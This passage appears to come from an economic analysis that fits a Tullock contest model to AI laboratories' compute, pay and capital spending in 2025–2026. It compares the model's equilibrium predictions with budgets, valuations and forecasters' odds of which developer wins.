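Gan's assumption that half of all compute goes to capability research is therefore about right for OpenAI in 2025 and probably too low for Anthropic in 2026. Gan doesn't count safety research in that half, but neither company separates it from other research.

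Epoch AI also has figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), which published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year. Both devoted a larger share to research than the American laboratories, as one would expect of companies with few paying customers. At an annual rate, OpenAI spent about 25 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and nearly 50 times as much as MiniMax. These figures are weak evidence about Chinese spending as a whole, because the data exclude privately held developers such as DeepSeek and laboratories inside larger groups such as Alibaba.

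The reported cost of training a single model is too narrow a measure of effort. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the run that produces a released model takes only a small share of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of that compute goes to other work, such as experiments to find which ideas are worth scaling up.

### Pay

Researchers contribute to effort too, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates from the filing that each employee cost Anthropic an average of $106,920 a month between July and September 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That average covers everyone on the payroll, including sales and office staff. The $1.7 billion total was about a sixth of the quarter's compute expense.

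Stock is a large part of this pay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%, excluding stock-based pay and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. If the company made no other adjustments, stock-based pay was about $1.1 billion in the quarter. Stock-based pay uses no cash, so it appears in operating costs but not in cash burn, and a series built from cash burn would leave out most of it.

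OpenAI's spending on pay is harder to estimate. Epoch AI counts about $1 billion of staff pay among the costs of running OpenAI's models from August to December 2025, along with $4 billion for inference. The accounts give only an upper limit for researchers' salaries and stock, which is the roughly $8 billion left in the research budget after payments to Microsoft. That money also has to cover compute from other suppliers.

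Meta's recruiting offers in 2025 are the best-known evidence of competition for talent, but the least useful for measuring spending over time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally courted researchers for its new laboratory, and one offer was reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Kabir notes that the researcher who accepted it left after a year. Companies usually pay out such packages over several years and withhold the rest from people who leave early, so Meta may have paid far less. Hiring a researcher from another laboratory at a higher salary also raises the industry's wage bill without increasing the number of researchers.

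The Chinese companies spent more on staff relative to compute than Anthropic did. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in nine months, or 27 cents for every dollar of compute, and Z.ai spent $72 million in six months, or 38 cents. Anthropic spent 17 cents per dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026. Counting only compute would therefore understate the smaller developers' effort more than the larger ones'.

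### The spending series

Among the measures in the table's second column, spending on research compute is the closest to effort in a race. It excludes customers' usage, and the company that spends the money also decides how to use the machines. But because it is measured in money, it depends on the price of computing as well as the amount. OpenAI's compute bill rose about 2.4 times between 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled over the year to December 2025.

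Epoch AI also estimates physical computing capacity in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. These figures don't depend on prices, and they cover laboratories whose parent companies don't report compute spending separately. But they include chips that serve customers, and the range for DeepMind, 1.0 to 2.5 million, is too wide to show whether it had more capacity than OpenAI or less than Anthropic. Anthropic had about 68% of OpenAI's capacity in December, but its compute bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

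| Firm | Measure | Period | Amount | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research compute | 2025 | $8–11bn | Estimates and leaked audited accounts (Epoch AI, Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Anthropic | Research compute | 2025 | $4.1bn | Estimate from press reports (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic | Research compute | Jan–Jun 2026 | Most of $8.9bn | Company filing, through Downing |
| Z.ai | Research compute | Jan–Jun 2025 | $0.18bn | Listing documents, through Epoch AI |
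| MiniMax | Research compute | Jan–Sep 2025 | $0.14bn | Listing documents, through Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | All compute | 2025 | $16–17bn | Press reports and testimony (Epoch AI) |
| OpenAI | All compute | 2026 | About $50bn | Plan, from testimony (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic | All compute | Jan–Sep 2026 | $18.8bn | Unaudited company filing, through Sacra |
| Anthropic | Pay | Jul–Sep 2026 | $1.7bn | Unaudited company filing, through Kabir |
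| OpenAI | All costs | 2025 | $34bn | Leaked audited accounts (Where's Your Ed At) |
| OpenAI | Cash burn | 2026 | $45bn | Forecast from unnamed sources (The Information) |
| Amazon | Capital expenditure | 2026 | About $220bn | Company guidance (Fitzgerald) |
| Alphabet | Capital expenditure | 2026 | $195–205bn | Company guidance (Fitzgerald) |
| Microsoft | Capital expenditure | 2026 | About $170bn | Company guidance (Chittum) |
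| Meta | Capital expenditure | 2026 | $135–145bn | Company guidance (Fitzgerald) |
| Anthropic | Commitments | Up to 20 years | $895bn | Company filing, through Rijo |
| OpenAI | Compute and infrastructure target | 2026–2030 | $856bn | Leaked presentation, through Stan |

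## Whether the AI race meets the model's assumptions

The spending figures can test the equilibrium only if AI developers roughly meet the model's assumptions. The model assumes that each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last, that effort raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, that the prize has a fixed size, that contestants do nothing but compete, and that each can spend as much as it likes. Developers depart from all of these assumptions to some extent. Some departures change the forecast by a few per cent, but others could change it severalfold.

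### What the next unit of compute costs

The best direct evidence that developers' costs are convex is Anthropic's statement that the short-term compute it buys "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that the company gave this higher cost as a main reason why its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 became a loss of $567 million in the third.

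Anthropic did not disclose the premium it paid for short-term compute, but any assumed premium implies a rough value for the cost exponent a. Short-term compute made up about half of the third-quarter bill. If it cost 50% more per unit than the rest, the last unit cost about 1.25 times the average, so a is about 1.25. If it cost twice as much, a is about 1.5. In the example with five developers and a $1 trillion prize, each developer's equilibrium spending would fall from $160 billion to $128 billion in the first case and $107 billion in the second.

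Part of the premium presumably pays for speed, though. A developer that can wait two years can sign a multi-year contract for the same machines, so its costs probably rise less steeply over five years than over one.

Shortages of chips, memory and electricity are weaker evidence for convexity than they seem, because they raise prices for everyone. In the model, a firm's cost depends only on its own effort. Suppose instead that the price of compute rises by b% for every 1% increase in the whole industry's demand. With a flat price for each buyer and r = 1, the first-order condition gives

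C = V·p(1 − p)/(1 + b·p)

If b is 1, each of the five developers spends $133 billion, compared with $80 billion if its own costs were quadratic. A developer with a fifth of the market bears only a fifth of the price increase it causes, so a shortage limits its spending much less than rising costs of its own would.

The shortage may also be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November 2026. Other price data from the same weeks are mixed. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the hourly rent of Nvidia's B300 chip fell to $10.85 in a week, while the B200's rose to $9.52 and older chips also became more expensive. If rents kept falling, new compute could become cheaper than compute under old contracts. That alone would not violate convexity,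 which compares purchases of different sizes made at the same date.

Economies of scale are a more serious objection. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to move work between four kinds of chip and several cloud providers. Such software costs about the same whether it manages a thousand chips or a million. Anthropic also plans to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centres built for it. It expects long-term savings from these leases, which a small developer could hardly sign.

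Algorithms can also create economies of scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. In its invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows about 364,000-fold for 100,000 times the raw compute, which corresponds to a cost exponent of 0.9. With r = 1, that would violate convexity only mildly, because every active developer would need at least a 10% chance of winning, and five equal developers have 20% each.

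### Compute and algorithms as sources of a lead

The case that spending buys a chance of winning rests largely on scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's errors fall predictably as developers train it with more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms.

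The assumption would fail if leads came mainly from ideas that money doesn't buy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, although he still considered compute vital for research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from his post that most Claude models released that year, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

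A developer can do a small training run and still have a large research budget. If a B200 chip sustains about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $265 million at the late-November rental price. Anthropic spent billions on research compute in the first half of 2026, enough to pay for many such runs and many experiments. Kaplan's statement is therefore evidence that the size of the final run doesn't decide the race, but total spending may still decide it.

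Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. If a developer's weight in the contest were proportional to its software progress, decisiveness would be 0.45 for compute alone and 1 for a budget that buys both labour and compute at constant prices.

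Those exponents also imply that a developer should spend more on labour than on compute, but Anthropic's payroll is about a sixth of its compute bill. The difference may arise because Tadepalli counts work by AI systems as labour, and AI systems run on compute. Good researchers may also be too scarce for developers to hire many more, even if they spent more.

Progress that every developer shares makes no difference to the contest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests on one scale to separate the effects of compute and software. Epoch AI summarizes the result as showing that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If all five developers become six times as efficient, their shares of total effective compute stay the same, and so do their chances of winning.

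Differences in timing matter. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which took it past OpenAI. Yet Anthropic had spent far less than OpenAI on compute in 2025. On this reading, each company's lead depended at least partly on when it mastered a technique. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published how much each technique contributed, so it is difficult to attribute the gains more precisely.

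In Tullock's model, one firm's effort only hurts its rivals, but in AI it may also reduce the compute they need later, because techniques spread. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a follower could reach last year's frontier with 2–6% of the compute the leader used.

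### Estimating decisiveness

Whether a lead in effort matters a little or a lot depends on decisiveness, r. For two developers, the success function implies

ln(p₁/p₂) = r·ln(x₁/x₂)

An analyst could estimate r from a record of who led and how much effort each developer had made. It would be the slope of a line relating the log odds of leading to the log ratio of efforts. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews the theory behind success functions and the difficulties of estimating them.

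In the earlier example of two firms with different unit costs, measuring spending instead of effort changes the conclusion. An analyst who measured effort by budget would see that the firms spent the same amount but got different results, and might conclude that money makes no difference.

Causation can also run the other way, since a leading developer attracts customers and investors and can then buy more compute. This would make estimates of r too high. The best evidence would come from changes in effort unrelated to a developer's prospects, such as a data centre opening late because a supplier's factory flooded.

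Even with perfect measurements, the AI race has produced too few leads to estimate r. If 2025 spending on research compute measured effort ($4.1 billion for Anthropic and $8–11 billion for OpenAI), Anthropic's chance of getting ahead of OpenAI would be 27–34% with r at 1 and 12–21% with r at 2. Anthropic did later take the lead, which favours the lower value, but only by a factor of about two. When one contestant makes twice the effort of the other, it takes about 270 independent contests to distinguish an r of 1 from an r of ½ with reasonable confidence.

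Leaderboards offer far more data. On LM Arena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn such votes into ratings, makes the odds of winning a vote depend on the difference between two capability scores. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* allows for this model in its analysis of developers' investments. If capability rises with the logarithm of effort, the odds equal relative effort raised to a power r, which is Tullock's success function. A gap of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one, so if ten times the effort adds 200 points, r is ½.

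Developers compete for customers rather than votes, and customers may respond more sharply than voters. In one version of the demand estimates in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, raising a model's capability by one standard deviation multiplies its market share relative to a rival at the same price by about 28. If ten times the effort raised capability by one standard deviation, r for market share would be about 1.4, and if it raised capability by half that much, r would be about 0.7. How much capability ten times the effort adds is probably the most valuable missing number in the comparison, because with a flat price for compute, an r below 1 guarantees a single equilibrium and an r above 1 does not.

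### A prize that does not stay the same

There is evidence that leads in AI are short, that the market grows with investment, and that developers compete for different customers. Any one of these would make a single prize of fixed size a poor description of the race.

*The Economic Depreciation* finds that a frontier model's share of revenue on the marketplace OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks, and that rivals' newer models take about four fifths of what it loses. A developer's lead in capability halves more slowly, in roughly 12 to 17 months, because data and methods carry over to its next model.

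Short leads can shrink the prize dramatically. Suppose that a lead is worth $100 billion a year and that investors discount future profits at 10% a year. A permanent lead would be worth $1 trillion. A lead that fades at 60% a year, the middle of the estimated range, would be worth about $143 billion. Each of five equal developers would then spend $23 billion on that contest instead of $160 billion, although it would soon have to compete again. (OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so leads may last longer among large companies that have built a particular model into their systems.)

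Developers that share a market may not all be competing for the same revenue. *Strategic Competition* finds lasting differences between developers. Cohere, for example, does unusually well in creative writing for its overall strength. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of programming work halves in nine weeks, its share of role-play halves in seven months, and its share of translation doesn't decline. A developer might rationally spend heavily on programming and little on the rest, and a contest model with a single prize would average over those choices.

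The size of the market also depends on what developers do. Better models attract new uses, but competition passes much of the benefit to customers. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that average prices fell by 39% that month, so customers spent only 8% more.

Suppose that the prize grows by g% when total effort grows by 1%. With r = 1 and a flat price for compute, the first-order condition becomes

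C = V·p·[1 − (1 − g)·p]

If g is ½ and the prize is $1 trillion at the equilibrium, each of five developers spends $180 billion instead of $160 billion, because some of its gain comes from new business rather than from rivals. If g is −½, so that greater effort shrinks the profit pool, each spends $140 billion. These changes are modest compared with the effect of short leads. A prize that varies with effort does matter for convergence, because the proof by Elkind and colleagues relies on the prize's total value staying the same as the firms adjust.

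### Rivals that own and supply one another

Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but have also invested in it. That gives them a reason to hold back, because some of what they win comes out of their own investment. If firm i owns a fraction h of firm j, its first-order condition becomes

V·(1 − pᵢ − h·pⱼ)/X = cᵢ′(xᵢ)

The extra term lowers the gain from each unit of effort, which lowers the best response. In the $200 raffle, if a firm owned 20% of its only rival and the rival bought 50 tickets, the firm would buy 39 instead of 50. The effect is smaller with five developers, because most of what a firm wins comes from rivals it has no stake in. A 10% stake in one of the four rivals would reduce a developer's best response from $160 billion to $150 billion.

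In the five-developer equilibrium, each extra dollar that one developer spends on compute reduces every other developer's expected winnings by 25 cents. A developer that sells compute to a rival should therefore want a profit of at least 25 cents on the dollar, if the rival couldn't get the compute elsewhere. If the rival would buy from someone else, refusing to sell would only lose the supplier a customer. Competition among suppliers may explain why SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Alphabet while training its own models.

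Such rentals also raise the cost of the supplier's own effort. When SpaceX uses a chip for research, it gives up the rent that Anthropic would have paid, so high rents discourage SpaceX's research even though it already owns the chip. SpaceX's accounts include what it paid for the chip but not the lost rent, so they understate the cost of its effort.

Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first, or learn enough about its plans to compete more effectively against it. The second risk would bring the race closer to the model in one respect, since a supplier that knows a rival's orders can choose its best response to them. Anthropic's plan to lease its own data centres would reduce both risks.

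Developers may also agree to limit the race. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on how capable their models become until they can understand and monitor them well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In response, Kaplan warned that a limit on this measure alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead. That shift would leave total spending about the same, so developers might keep the agreement without reducing their budgets.

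### Limits on what developers can choose

A developer that cannot raise enough money spends less than its best response, and its rivals adjust their spending. If investors capped two of the five developers at $100 billion each, the other three would raise their spending from $160 billion to about $185 billion each. Total spending would fall only from $800 billion to $755 billion. The model might therefore still predict the industry's total fairly well when financial limits make its predictions for individual companies inaccurate.

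A cap is consistent with convex costs, because it acts like a cost that suddenly becomes extremely steep. But the model's link between a developer's spending and its chance of winning no longer holds under a cap, since a capped developer would like to buy more at the current price. Some of the money that relaxes these caps comes from other contestants. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

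Delivery times also limit developers' choices. Anthropic has signed up for $125–150 billion of capacity that will only start between 2028 and 2031, and by then it may want much more or much less.

Long contracts can also stop a developer from reacting at all. Suppose A already holds 50 tickets in the $200 raffle, can buy more for $1.25 each, and can resell its tickets for only 80 cents each. If B buys 50, another ticket is worth $1 to A, which is less than the buying price but more than the resale price, so A neither buys nor sells. A's best response is to stay at 50 if B buys anywhere from 20 to 130 tickets. An observer would see no reaction from A as B's purchases rose more than sixfold, even though A was best-responding throughout.

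## Comparing equilibrium spending with actual spending

Nobody can observe the prize in the AI race, so an analyst can make the equilibrium match any budget by choosing a suitable prize. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a total of about $730 billion in 2026. Four identical firms spend three quarters of the prize when r/a is 1, so a prize of $973 billion fits their budgets. In January the same companies planned to spend about $640 billion, which fitted a prize of $853 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would fit a prize of $1,333 billion. If r/a is ½ instead of 1, the prize that fits the $730 billion budget is $1,947 billion.

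No published work seems to fit a Tullock contest to AI developers' spending. Gan comes closest, but he fits his contest to an assumed share of compute rather than to dollars spent. He chooses the contest sensitivity, which sets how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning, so that three competing labs devote half of their compute to research. He notes that this target determines only the product of the sensitivity and the prize's share of the labs' total value. His baseline, a sensitivity of 0.075 a month and a prize share of one half, therefore fits as well as a sensitivity of 0.15 a month and a prize share of one quarter.

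Predictions from Gan's model therefore depend heavily on the prize he assumes. If the sensitivity stays at 0.075, lowering the prize share to a quarter cuts research from 50% of compute to 8%, and raising it to three quarters pushes research to the model's ceiling of 95%. But the model can't produce a 50% research share at any sensitivity if full-speed development would take less than about 13 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

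Contestants may spend heavily without expecting to gain. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person. Firms in the model race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

### Yearly budgets and lifetime prizes

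The $730 billion is one year's spending, whereas a company's valuation reflects all the future profits investors expect. To compare the two, an analyst has to add up several years of spending or convert the valuation into a yearly amount.

A chart by the fund manager Vanguard shows capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies of $777 billion in 2026 and consensus forecasts of $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. These figures may cover more than the four companies above. Discounted at 10% a year, the five years of spending are worth about $4.4 trillion today. With four identical firms, the implied prize is $5.9 trillion if r/a is 1 and $11.8 trillion if it is ½. Each is about six times the prize implied by 2026 spending alone.

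A prize can also be converted into a yearly amount. At a 10% discount rate, $1 trillion is worth the same as $100 billion a year forever. The short leads described earlier matter much less in yearly terms, because developers have to keep competing for new ones. If leads fade at 60% a year and total profits are steady, the amount at stake each year falls by only 14%.

If the next few years will permanently decide the race, yearly amounts are misleading because developers should spend most of the money now. A $1 trillion prize could then justify spending $750 billion in 2026 alone. Any comparison of one year's budget with the equilibrium therefore depends on an assumption about how long the race will last.

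### Outside estimates of the prize

Stock market valuations are an obvious way to estimate the prize. In June 2026 Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, examined what could justify valuing the company at $965 billion. The Next Web later reported, in *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, that Anthropic was aiming for nearly $2 trillion, more than SpaceX's $1.77 trillion. Before Anthropic listed, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket (*What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*) put the chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion at about 84%.

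The estimated prize depends heavily on how Anthropic's value is interpreted. If $2 trillion is the whole prize, four identical firms with r/a at 1 would together spend $150 billion a year. But a share price reflects the profit that investors expect after the company's spending on the contest, allowing for the chance that it loses. In equilibrium, that expected profit is p²·V when r/a is 1. A firm with a one-in-four chance of winning would be worth a sixteenth of the prize, so a $2 trillion company implies a prize of $32 trillion and industry spending of $2.4 trillion a year. The second calculation follows the model more closely, but it attributes all of Anthropic's value to a contest among identical firms.

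Developers' own figures for the market are even larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, describes reports that Anthropic would put its total addressable market at more than $30 trillion, compared with the $28.5 trillion SpaceX had claimed. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would earn each year if it captured every possible sale, so it is neither a profit nor a forecast. Abundanist's *The AGI Windfall Mirage* points out that SpaceX attributes about 80% of its figure to business applications, although the global market for software and information technology is $5–6 trillion. Most of the difference must be wages that AI might replace.

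Nolan reports that Anthropic aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, less than 1% of the market the company describes.

The table shows these estimates converted into yearly prizes, along with the predicted total spending by four identical firms. The calculations use a 10% discount rate and assume that developers keep 30% of revenue as profit before paying for the race.

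| Estimate of the prize | Prize per year | Predicted spending if r/a = 1 | Predicted spending if r/a = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $2tn valuation is the whole prize | $200bn | $150bn | $75bn |
| Four developers each sell $200bn a year | $240bn | $180bn | $90bn |
| Developers capture a tenth of a $30tn market | $900bn | $675bn | $338bn |
| A $2tn valuation is each firm's expected profit | $3,200bn or $1,280bn | $2,400bn | $480bn |
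| Developers capture the whole $30tn market | $9,000bn | $6,750bn | $3,375bn |

The highest prediction is ninety times the lowest, and actual spending of $730 billion falls between them. The prediction is within 8% of actual spending if we assume that a tenth of the market is captured, but less than half of actual spending if we assume a twentieth. The companies' statements give no reason to prefer a tenth to a twentieth.

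Even if the prize were known, the largest prediction of spending would be nearly four times the smallest, because the rough values of r and a in the previous section allow r/a to be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.1.

### Budgets and chances of winning

The relation between spending and p(1 − p) allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the prize. If the four companies share the same V, r and a, the midpoints of their October guidance imply the following chances of winning.

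| Company | 2026 capital expenditure | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | 33% |
| Alphabet | $200bn | 28% |
| Microsoft | $170bn | 22% |
| Meta | $140bn | 17% |

Of the chances of winning that the companies' budgets imply, only Alphabet's is close to what forecasters estimate. In 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Alphabet a 33.1% chance of developing the first AGI, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%, according to a forecast shown beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*. That leaves at most 19% for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together, whereas their budgets imply 72%. The Information also reports that Google DeepMind was the favourite to develop AGI first in two markets on Manifold, where people bet with play money.

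Amazon's position as favourite is further evidence that capital expenditure doesn't measure effort in the race, because some of Amazon's money improves Anthropic's chance of winning rather than Amazon's own. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists a commitment by Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

Betting on AI leaderboards gives Amazon no more support. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists the results of monthly Polymarket bets on which company would have the top-ranked model. Anthropic won eight of the months from August 2025 to October 2026, and Google won the other seven.

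The odds in these contests are a poor substitute for the chances in the Tullock model, however, because the model uses the chance that a developer expected when it set its budget. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports mid-October market odds of 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and less than 1% for OpenAI. By 24 November, DeFi Rate put Google's chance of winning that month at 97%. By then the competing AI models already existed, and developers had already done most of the spending that produced them.

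Odds with a longer horizon can also swing too quickly to explain budgets. Early in 2026, Octagon AI showed a 48% chance that Google's Gemini would be the best AI at the end of the year and a 21% chance for Anthropic's Claude. Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* later showed Claude at 59% and Gemini at 18.5%. If those were chances of winning the prize, and nothing else had changed, Alphabet's equilibrium spending would have fallen by about 40%. Alphabet instead raised its spending guidance by 11% between January and October.

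### The laboratories' research compute

Research compute is a better measure of effort, but comparable figures exist for only two of the leading laboratories. OpenAI spent 2.0 to 2.7 times as much on it as Anthropic in 2025.

The model cannot explain a gap that large if OpenAI and Anthropic have the same V, r and a. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, which implies that OpenAI should have spent only 12% more. A higher estimate for OpenAI would not be enough to explain the gap. Because p(1 − p) never exceeds ¼, a developer should spend at most 1.7 times as much as a rival with an 18.2% chance. If OpenAI's chance was 21.2%, the model would match the gap only if Anthropic's chance was 7–9%.

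The gap narrowed in 2026 but did not disappear. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on all compute during the year, about 70% more than the roughly $29 billion Anthropic will spend if its fourth-quarter bill is the same as its third. The newer Metaculus forecast puts Anthropic ahead, so in equilibrium OpenAI would spend 13% less than Anthropic.

Forecasts match computing capacity better than they match budgets. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 28% of the five largest American laboratories' combined capacity, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 20%, Meta 16% and SpaceX 10%. If capacity is effort and r is 1, each laboratory's share is also its chance of winning. The shares for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are within nine percentage points of both Metaculus forecasts.

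That modestly supports the success function, though forecasters may have looked at who had the most chips. It provides little evidence about the equilibrium, because developers' chances of winning could track their computing capacity even if none of them chose that capacity as a best response to its rivals.

### When components become dearer

With costs of k·xᵃ, a rise in component prices that affects every firm should leave budgets unchanged, as explained earlier.

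Meta instead raised its 2026 spending guidance with its first-quarter results, by $10 billion to $125–145 billion, an 8% increase at the midpoint. Ehsan, in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*, reports that the company cited higher component prices and additional data centre costs. In October, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reported that soaring infrastructure costs were forcing some of Microsoft's rivals to raise more money from capital markets. This too suggests that companies paid more when prices rose, instead of keeping to a fixed budget.

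Microsoft's own spending is harder to interpret. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft invested $45.2 billion between July and September, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast. The late deliveries mentioned earlier could explain the shortfall even if prices were rising.

Meta's increase contradicts the simplest version of the model, but there are at least three ways to reconcile them. First, Meta may have been unable to cut its orders within a year. Second, a half-built data centre is worth little without chips, so a company that has started one may pay whatever they cost and adjust only its later projects. Third, the model predicts how spending differs between two equilibria, and a budget revised after three months may reflect spending that is still adjusting from one to the other.

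The prize may also have grown. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the start of the year to $47 billion in May and more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Nolan. If Meta expected similar growth, it had a reason to spend more regardless of component prices.

Alternatively, the cost curve may not be a power function. Suppose that half of a company's spending is on components at a constant unit price, and the other half is on sites and electricity, whose total cost rises with the square of the quantity. If components become 20% more expensive for all four firms, each buys about 4% less and spends about 4% more. Component prices would have to rise by more than 40% to produce Meta's 8% increase in spending. Higher costs specific to Meta would not explain the increase, because a firm with less than a 50% chance of winning spends less when its costs rise relative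 to its rivals'.

Data on chip quantities would test the model more precisely than data on spending. If higher component prices led companies to order fewer chips than they had planned, the model would be at least partly right, even if budgets rose. However, companies announce their budgets in dollars and rarely disclose how much they cut their planned chip orders.

### How much the parameters can explain

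A defender of the model can make every budget fit by letting the parameters differ between companies. He and colleagues already allow each contestant its own productivity and its own elasticity of effort, the percentage by which its weight in the contest rises when it makes 1% more effort. Companies may also value the prize differently. If M stands for a company's own value of (r/a)·V, the spending relation becomes

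C = M·p(1 − p)

For any budget and any chance of winning between 0 and 100%, some value of M makes the budget equal to equilibrium spending. Suppose Amazon has a 5% chance of winning and Alphabet has the 33.1% that Metaculus gives it. Their budgets then imply an M of $4.6 trillion for Amazon and $0.9 trillion for Alphabet. OpenAI's 2025 research budget fits the August forecast if its M was 1.7 to 2.4 times Anthropic's.

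There are plausible reasons for such differences. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's management as believing that its cloud division can reach $1 trillion of revenue in five to ten years, so perhaps Amazon values the prize unusually highly. OpenAI may face a flatter cost curve than Anthropic. But an analyst who infers these differences from the budgets is no longer predicting the budgets. If four companies share the same M and their chances are estimated independently of their spending, the analyst can test three spending ratios. No ratios are left to test if M is chosen separately for each company to match its budget.

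Even then, the model sets a lower limit on the prize. With r/a at 1 or less, a firm never spends more than a quarter of its M, so Amazon's $220 billion budget requires an M of at least $880 billion a year. If the budget were all race effort and an independent estimate put Amazon's M below that limit, the model would be wrong about Amazon, whatever Amazon's chance of winning. The first two estimates in the table of prizes, $200 billion and $240 billion a year, are far below the limit.

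Changes over time offer another test, provided that r and a stay fixed for each company and the prize grows at the same rate for all of them. Between the two Metaculus forecasts, OpenAI's chance of developing AGI first rose only from 21.2% to 21.6%, while its planned compute budget for 2026 was about three times what it spent in 2025. This fits the model if the prize tripled. Anthropic's chance rose from 18.2% to 26.4%, which under the model should have raised its spending by a further 30%, to 3.9 times the 2025 level. Its actual spending is on course to reach about 4.2 times that level.

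This is the closest match between the model and actual spending, and it did not require a separate parameter for each company, but it is a single observation. It relies on a planned figure for OpenAI and an assumed fourth quarter for Anthropic, and it counts all compute, including compute used to serve customers. Part of Anthropic's increase came from the higher price of short-term compute. Companies could also have produced a similar pattern by simply raising their compute budgets as their sales grew.

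## Testing whether developers best-respond to their rivals

When a rival changes its plans, a company that best-responds to its rivals adjusts its compute budget, but one that ties its budget to its sales does not.

### The direction of the reaction

When rivals raise their total effort, a firm in a Tullock contest should raise its own only if its chance of winning exceeds one half. Otherwise it should cut back. This follows from the slope formula given earlier, which becomes simpler in percentages. With r = 1, a 1% rise in rivals' total effort changes the effort of a firm with chance p and cost exponent a by about

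(2p − 1)/(2p + a − 1) per cent

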